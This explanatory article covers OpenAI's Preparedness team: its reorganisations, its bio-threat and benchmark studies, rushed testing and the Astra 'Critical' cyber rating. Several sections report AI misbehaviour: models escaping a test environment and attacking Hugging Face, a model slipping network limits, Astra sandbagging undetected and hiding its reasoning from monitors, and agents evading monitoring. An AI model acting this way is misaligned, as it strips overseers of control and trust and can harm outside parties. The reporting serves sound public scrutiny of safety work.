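OpenAI had already closed three other safety teams. It disbanded Superalignment in May 2024, after its leaders, Ilya Sutskever and Jan Leike, resigned. Leike wrote that safety had "taken a backseat to shiny products", and Fortune later reported that the team never received the computing power OpenAI had promised it. AGI Readiness, which advised on how prepared OpenAI and the world were for AGI, closed in October 2024 when its leader, Miles Brundage, resigned. Mission Alignment closed in February 2026 after 16 months. Its leader, Joshua Achiam, became "chief futurist" and announced in July that he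 was leaving too. The Next Web's *OpenAI has folded safety into research again* gives the dates of the last two closures.

### Has OpenAI disbanded the team?

The Financial Times reported in August that OpenAI had disbanded Preparedness at the end of July. Weeks earlier, the company's models had escaped a test environment and attacked Hugging Face, a site where developers share AI models. According to CTech's *OpenAI disbands team tasked with preparing for catastrophic AI risks*, the newspaper also reported that existing teams would continue the work, with different teams responsible for areas such as cybersecurity and biology.

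An OpenAI spokesperson replied on 18 August, telling TNW, "We have not disbanded the Preparedness team." The spokesperson said that research leaders for cybersecurity, biology and chemistry, and AI self-improvement all reported to Jain, "our head of safety". TNW added the denial to its article and admitted that it should have asked OpenAI for comment before publishing. The Financial Times did not withdraw its report.

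Both sides say that the work continues and that OpenAI has divided it by subject, but they disagree about whether the specialists who do it still form a team. The three subjects in OpenAI's statement are also the three Tracked Categories in version 2 of the Framework, so the new structure follows the company's own rules quite closely. TNW found no sign that anyone had lost a job.

OpenAI's statement doesn't settle whether the team still exists. The spokesperson denied that it had been disbanded but did not name a head of Preparedness or say that the three leaders worked as one group. The fact that all three reported to Jain is weak evidence that they did, because Jain was in charge of OpenAI's safety teams more generally.

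Scandinaro's new role supports the Financial Times's account. TNW reports that he stayed at OpenAI but now works on what happens when AI systems improve themselves, a narrower subject than his old one. He may be the self-improvement leader the spokesperson mentioned, but OpenAI did not name that person. If nobody replaced him, the team no longer has the single leader OpenAI spent months looking for.

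The company's job advertisements support its denial. In one, *Researcher, Recursive Self-Improvement Safety*, still online in October 2026, OpenAI wrote that "Preparedness is hiring" and placed the team inside Safety Systems. The researcher would work on ways to monitor models more capable than people, search automatically for hidden misbehaviour, and track how far AI was taking over the work of OpenAI's technical staff. The researcher would also design technical ways to check whether companies or countries were keeping to future AI safety agreements.

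The advertisement has no publication date, and companies often leave old descriptions online. But if OpenAI wrote it after July, it suggests that a smaller Preparedness team survives, with a focus on self-improvement and loss of control. That would be quite a change, because OpenAI had told applicants in an earlier advertisement that the team watched for catastrophic misuse, whereas the later one asked them to work on any protection against losing control of AI.

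OpenAI's *Threat Modeler, Preparedness*, also undated, describes a broader team. The person hired would study misuse as well as loss of control, work closely with "Bio and Cyber Leads", and take charge of the company's "holistic approach" to forecasting severe risks. So OpenAI had, or was planning, separate leaders for biology and cybersecurity while it was still hiring for a Preparedness team, and having such leaders does not by itself mean that the team is gone.

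OpenAI probably broke up the team Scandinaro had led, but may have kept a smaller group with the same name. In April 2025 it had similarly spread the work over several teams and left the top job empty, then advertised for a new head eight months later. The company could clear up most of the confusion by saying who leads Preparedness now and which staff belong to it.

### Should safety specialists have their own team?

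OpenAI presented the change as an improvement. Its president, Greg Brockman, said that more capable technology required "more robust" safeguards and that the company wanted "deeper integration between research, safety and security and model development". Chen had given a similar reason for the July merger.

There is a good case for this. TNW pointed out that a central risk team can become a place where people file warnings and nobody acts on them. Its members may also know less about a model than the people who build it. A biologist who works with the developers from the start could notice a problem in time to change the training. Many security organisations have moved their specialists into engineering teams for the same reason.

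Critics of the July merger argued, according to The Next Web, that a safety team inside research has less independence, and less power to delay or block a product, than one that reports separately. A specialist may find it harder to object to a launch when the same managers are responsible for finishing the model.

Both arguments are plausible, but the second needs a qualification here, because the Preparedness team could only advise and had been part of Safety Systems for more than a year before the merger. By dividing the team, OpenAI mainly stood to lose an overview of all the risks together and a person whom outsiders and staff could hold responsible for that overview.

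This overview matters because a danger can belong to more than one of the company's categories. A model that is good at hacking could use that skill to escape its developers' control, which concerns both the cybersecurity and the self-improvement specialists. The SAG can still compare evidence from all of them, but it may miss a danger that involves two teams if neither reports it.

In early August, before the disbanding became public, OpenAI slowed work on its next model because of the model's hacking abilities. TNW counted this in OpenAI's favor, since someone inside the company could evidently still hold a model back. But it is only modest evidence for the new structure. If the Financial Times is right, OpenAI had disbanded the old team only days earlier, so that team could have done much of the work behind the decision. OpenAI has not said who decided to slow the work.

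The reorganisations also strained staff. The Financial Times reported growing frustration and burnout, and one of its sources described "a bubbling sense of anxiety" that the company was not focused enough. TNW reported that Leike had told the newspaper OpenAI was ignoring safety in favour of shiny products. He had written almost exactly the same thing when he resigned in 2024, so the remark adds little about the new arrangement.

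Others saw the upheaval mainly as a business decision. OpenAI was preparing to sell shares to the public, and Altman had told employees to drop "side quests" and concentrate on ChatGPT. Safety staff were not the only ones affected. By Business Insider's count, twelve executives had left during the year, including the heads of revenue and applications. A source told Axios that people viewed the departures as a "long-overdue clearing of underperforming leadership". Axios did not make clear whether the source included the safety leaders, and a manager's poor performance would not explain why OpenAI divided a whole team.

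### Since August

Another safety leader, David Robinson, announced his resignation in an essay in The Atlantic on 3 October 2026. He had led work on transparency in OpenAI's safety organisation. The News International's *OpenAI safety leader who led 12 launch reports quits* (2026) reported that he had spent three and a half years at the company and written the safety reports for 12 launches.

Robinson argued that AI companies were not being "nearly careful enough" and that OpenAI rushed between launches, leaving too little room for care. He blamed the company's culture more than any gap in its rules. Bloomberg's *OpenAI Employee Quits With Call for Nuclear-Level Safeguards* (2026) quoted him as saying that OpenAI "has thrived by trial and error", which he contrasted with the care people take in running nuclear plants. OpenAI replied that it continues to strengthen its safety and security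 practices.

His criticism is relevant to Preparedness even though he was not writing as a member of the team. If the main problem is the speed of launches, it matters less whether the specialists sit in one team or three, because they will have too little time either way.

In November, OpenAI announced a pilot in which outside organisations would examine its models, safeguards and monitoring. OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* names Apollo Research, Goodfire, METR and Transluce. They will work in a secure environment on OpenAI's premises, under rules that cover conflicts of interest, disputes and what they may publish. The assessors could give outsiders a better view of safety work whose leaders OpenAI has mostly not named.

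## What has the team tested, and how do outsiders judge the testing?

The Preparedness team published its first large experiment on 31 January 2024, six weeks after the beta Framework. *Building an early warning system for LLM-aided biological threat creation*, by Tejal Patwardhan, Kevin Liu and colleagues, describes a test of whether GPT-4 helps people plan a biological attack more than the internet already does. The researchers recruited 50 biologists with doctorates and laboratory experience, and 50 students who had taken at least one university biology course. They randomly assigned people in each group to use either the internet alone or the internet and GPT-4. The biologists with GPT-4 had a research version that did not refuse dangerous questions.

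The participants answered questions about each stage of making and releasing a biological threat, and graders marked the answers out of ten. Biologists with GPT-4 scored 0.88 points higher for accuracy than those without it, and 0.82 higher for completeness. Among the students, the differences were 0.25 and 0.41. None of these differences was statistically significant, so chance could plausibly explain them. OpenAI concluded that GPT-4 gave at most a mild advantage.

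The result is less reassuring than it sounds. Gary Marcus, a psychologist who often criticises AI companies, objected that a study this small, with only about 25 biologists in each group, can easily miss a real effect. OpenAI had also set a stricter threshold for statistical significance because it was testing several measures at once. It acknowledged that the difference in total accuracy would have been significant if it had tested only that measure.

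The experiment also covered only planning on paper, over a few hours, so it could not show whether anyone would succeed in a laboratory. The researchers admitted that nobody knew how large a gain in scores would be dangerous.

The team also worked on two benchmarks, which are sets of tasks for comparing models. SWE-bench Verified (August 2024) measures whether a model can fix real bugs in open-source software. Researchers at Princeton and elsewhere had made the original version, but some of its tasks were impossible as written, and others had tests that rejected correct answers. OpenAI hired 93 software developers to check the tasks and, with the original researchers, selected 500 tasks to keep. GPT-4o solved 33% of these, compared with 16% of the original set. The original version had therefore understated models' abilities, which is more dangerous in a safety test than overstating them.

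OpenAI said in February 2026 that the improved benchmark had lost its value, the research group Epoch AI reports in *SWE-bench Verified* (2026). Models had seen some of the problems in training, and many of the tests that OpenAI audited still rejected correct solutions, so the developers hired to find such faults had evidently missed some.

MLE-bench (October 2024) measures machine-learning engineering, an ability that matters for AI self-improvement. The team took 75 past competitions from Kaggle, a site where people compete to build the most accurate models, and compared AI systems with the human entrants. OpenAI's o1-preview, the best model the team tried, did well enough for at least a bronze medal in 16.9% of the competitions. By January 2026 an AI system, ML-Master 2.0, had reached medal level in 56%, which left much less room to measure further progress.

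### Testing against the clock

The first serious complaints about the team's tests were that they were rushed. In July 2024, the Washington Post reported that OpenAI had pressed safety staff to hurry the tests of GPT-4o so that it could launch the model in May. One person told the newspaper that the company had planned the launch party before it knew whether the model was safe to release, and said, "We basically failed at the process." A member of the Preparedness team said that the team had finished its tests, but in a single week, and that the company was rethinking how it did them. An OpenAI spokesperson said that the company hadn't cut corners but that the launch had been stressful.

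The team member's account is the most useful because they admitted that the schedule was poor even while defending the work. The Wall Street Journal later reported that staff had nine days to test GPT-4o and that analysis after the launch put it above OpenAI's internal standard for persuasion. That conflicts with OpenAI's published safety report, which rated the model "medium" for persuasion, the highest level at which the beta framework allowed a release.

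In April 2025, the Financial Times reported that OpenAI now gave staff and outside testers just days for work that had once taken months. Testers had six months with GPT-4, and one said that they had found some of its dangerous abilities only after two months. Some of the people testing o3, a reasoning model, had less than a week. The newspaper also reported that OpenAI often tested earlier versions of a model than the one it released. OpenAI replied that those versions were practically identical to the final ones, that automated tests had made the work faster, and that it had struck a good balance between speed and thoroughness.

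Automation is a fair answer for existing tests, since a computer can repeat them on every new model in hours. It's a weaker answer to the GPT-4 tester, who argued that people need time to find dangers nobody has written a test for. Madry meant the same thing by "paranoia". In both years the complaints were mainly about the company's launch dates, which the team didn't set.

### Ratings of the whole company

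SaferAI, a French non-profit, is one of two organisations that have graded OpenAI on risk more generally. It scores companies' written safety frameworks against 65 criteria, which cover how a company identifies, analyses and treats risks, and how it governs that work. In 2025 it gave OpenAI 33%, which it classed as weak. The best score, Anthropic's, was only 35%.

The Future of Life Institute, which campaigns for stricter control of AI, asks independent experts to grade AI companies for its AI Safety Index. For the December 2025 edition, eight experts graded eight companies on 35 indicators in six areas, using public documents and a survey of the companies. OpenAI came second with a C+ and 2.31 points, behind Anthropic with 2.67. No company scored above a D for its plans to keep control of AI more capable than people.

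These ratings provide little information about the Preparedness team itself, because a company can write a good framework and test badly, or the reverse. Neither organisation repeated the team's experiments. Both ratings also came before 2026, when OpenAI had to apply its rules to a far more dangerous model.

### The Hugging Face incident

In July 2026, OpenAI models escaped from an isolated environment during a test of their hacking abilities and broke into parts of OpenAI's research systems and Hugging Face's. OpenAI said in *Democratic governance of frontier AI, part II* that it had reduced their safeguards to measure the risk fully, and that nobody had told the models to attack Hugging Face.

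The harm came from a capability evaluation, the kind of test the Preparedness team was created to run. OpenAI hasn't said what part the team had in this one. The model mainly responsible was an internal research model that the company did not plan to release, according to the Japanese news report *OpenAI、開発中AIの安全策を3段階で公表 訓練はネット遮断、停止は35秒以内* (日本時事新聞, 2026). Fortune (2026) reported that OpenAI has since deactivated the model.

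OpenAI was not monitoring this model when it escaped. Constantin (2026) reported in *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* that Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, said the company had underestimated what the model could do. That is partly a failure of evaluation, since capability evaluations are meant to estimate what models can do. But The Stack quotes a Financial Times report that OpenAI had been warned about such an incident, after earlier tests showed that models could escape. If so, the tests had revealed the danger and the company had failed to act in time.

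In October 2026, METR reported in *Red-Teaming OpenAI's Internal Agent Monitoring Systems* that two outside researchers with extensive access had found several ways for AI agents to evade the monitoring OpenAI used in July.

### How OpenAI applied its rules to Astra

OpenAI had promised to halt development of any Critical model until it had specified safeguards. The first case came on the night of 6 August, when OpenAI concluded that it could not rule out Critical hacking abilities in Astra. It announced this the next day in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) and stopped all internal work on Astra that did not yet meet new security requirements.

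OpenAI gathered more evidence over the next three weeks. Astra scored 100% on ExploitBench, a public test of turning known software flaws into working attacks. OpenAI suspected the model had seen some of the answers in training, so it built a similar test from 20 serious flaws disclosed more recently. Astra did much better on this test than GPT-5.6 Sol, the company's previous leading model, and used two flaws that nobody had known about. Experts then tested Astra on a well-protected browser and operating system. It found new flaws in both and combined them into working attacks.

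On 1 September OpenAI declared Astra Critical. Version 2 reserves that rating for models that can do this in "many" well-protected systems. OpenAI's published examples come from only a few, so the company seems to have acted cautiously, without waiting for complete proof. The testing deserves credit for identifying the danger before the public had the model.

*Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026), dated 18 August, describes a two-week pause in reinforcement learning on the latest models OpenAI intended to release, including some of Astra's training. Reinforcement learning is a stage of training in which a model learns by trial and reward. The company linked the slowdown to both the Hugging Face incident and the early evidence about Astra. Smaller-scale training continued under stricter controls. OpenAI held back its largest planned run for longer and restarted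 it on 28 August, four days before it declared Astra Critical.

Whether OpenAI kept the promise depends on when Astra reached Critical. If that was 1 September, OpenAI could say its safeguards were ready by then and it had nothing left to halt. But Astra's abilities were much the same in early August, when OpenAI already suspected the model was Critical and continued some of the work. The company declared the model Critical and its safeguards good enough in the same announcement, so the rule never took full effect. A rule that applied from the first serious suspicion would have been harder to satisfy this way.

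OpenAI did specify safeguards, against both people who misuse Astra and harmful actions by the model itself:

- Inside the company, it required stronger isolation from the internet, encrypted copies of the model, and a test of the model's behaviour before staff could use it.
- It monitored Astra whenever the model used tools, and expected staff to pause any activity that might have crossed a critical security boundary if they could not rule this out within 30 minutes. It put the cost of the monitoring at about 20% of the computing power used to run the models being monitored.
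- For customers, it trained Astra to refuse more requests for help with hacking, added automatic checks for misuse and for unauthorised actions, and limited the most advanced hacking abilities to a small group of testers at first.

In tests with prompts designed to get around its refusals, Astra refused 91.5% of forbidden requests for help with hacking, compared with 59% for GPT-5.6 Sol. About one in twelve requests to Astra still got past this layer of protection. OpenAI also built a test based on the Hugging Face incident, which gave models a chance to attack the surrounding systems instead of doing a very hard task. Without its normal safeguards, GPT-5.6 Sol tried this in 56% of cases and Astra in none.

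OpenAI released the model as GPT-6 Astra on 3 September. Its *Safety overview* (2026), published that day, reported that Astra was harder to monitor than GPT-5.6 Sol. Much of the monitoring relies on the reasoning that a model writes out before it acts. Astra had more control over this reasoning and was less likely to reveal anything incriminating in it. When testers told Astra to do badly on purpose, it could do so without being caught.

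This makes the other results less certain. A model that can hide its abilities could pass a capability evaluation it should fail, and good behaviour in a test is weaker evidence if the model can conceal its reasons. OpenAI stressed that it had mostly seen this when it instructed Astra to evade the monitors, and that Astra broke security rules less often than its predecessor. The company deserves some credit for publishing the finding on launch day.

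OpenAI had expected to update the Preparedness Framework before any model reached Critical, but the update did not arrive in time. The company did not promise to "evolve" the document until 18 August, and it released Astra under version 2. On 28 September, OpenAI proposed in *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* that developers should make a structured, evidence-based argument that a training run is safe before they continue it, similar to the safety arguments made in other dangerous industries. It was still "working on a framework" for its newer practices, and it did not say whether this would replace the Preparedness Framework.

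OpenAI posted no new Preparedness Framework on its *Safety* page between 7 October and 9 November. Its Frontier Governance Framework, published in May 2026, explains how the company's practices meet the law in California and the European Union, and OpenAI (2026) wrote that the Preparedness Framework "remains the foundation" of its approach. OpenAI therefore designed its first safeguards for a Critical model without a published standard that outsiders could use to judge them.

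### Christiano, Robinson and OpenAI's own account

Paul Christiano, a researcher who helped develop methods for training AI from human feedback, joined the board of OpenAI's non-profit on 9 September, less than a week after the release. He would also serve on the SSC, the committee that oversees decisions under the Framework. In *Personal statement on joining the OpenAI board*, Christiano (2026) wrote that joining was neither an endorsement nor a criticism of the company's safety practices. But he did not think the industry, including OpenAI, was on track to reduce the risk of losing control of AI to an acceptable level. He put that risk at 4% over the next year and 15% over the next three, and called these figures subjective.

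He joined because he thought OpenAI could significantly reduce the risk if it "rises to the occasion". He wanted developers to slow down where necessary and share evidence of how well their safeguards work, and he said the world should judge developers by behaviour and results that outsiders can verify. This sensible standard also applies to the SSC's own work.

David Robinson reached a harsher conclusion when he left in October. He called his former colleagues smart and hard-working, but objected to the company's haste and pointed to its failure to stop its models from escaping during testing. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI safety staffer quits, says AI labs should run like nuclear plants*, reported that he wanted AI companies to adopt slow planning and layers of backup, so that one person's mistake could not cause a disaster.

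In the week he resigned, OpenAI shelved the launch of a later version of Astra because it had failed the company's own safety tests. This is some evidence against his view, since it suggests that test results could still stop a release.

OpenAI gave its own account on 18 November in *Managing frontier AI risk*, which described four layers of protection: training models to behave as intended, limiting what they can access, blocking dangerous requests and actions, and monitoring them so that staff can step in. This is close to what Robinson had asked for. According to 日本時事新聞, OpenAI admitted that it could not yet rely on a model's good behaviour alone during research, so it now trains frontier models without an internet connection. It can also stop a research model's output within 35 seconds of being told to.

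The new layers had already faced one real test on 20 September, when a model in training got round the network restrictions and sent questions to an outside chatbot. The monitoring system raised the alarm within 15 minutes and a person began checking three minutes later, but the work did not stop for two and a half hours. OpenAI then halted training and evaluation of its most capable models until 1 October while it looked for the cause. The monitoring was a big improvement on July, when OpenAI had none on the model that escaped. But if this alert was of the most serious kind, staff took far longer to stop the work than the 30 minutes OpenAI had set in August.
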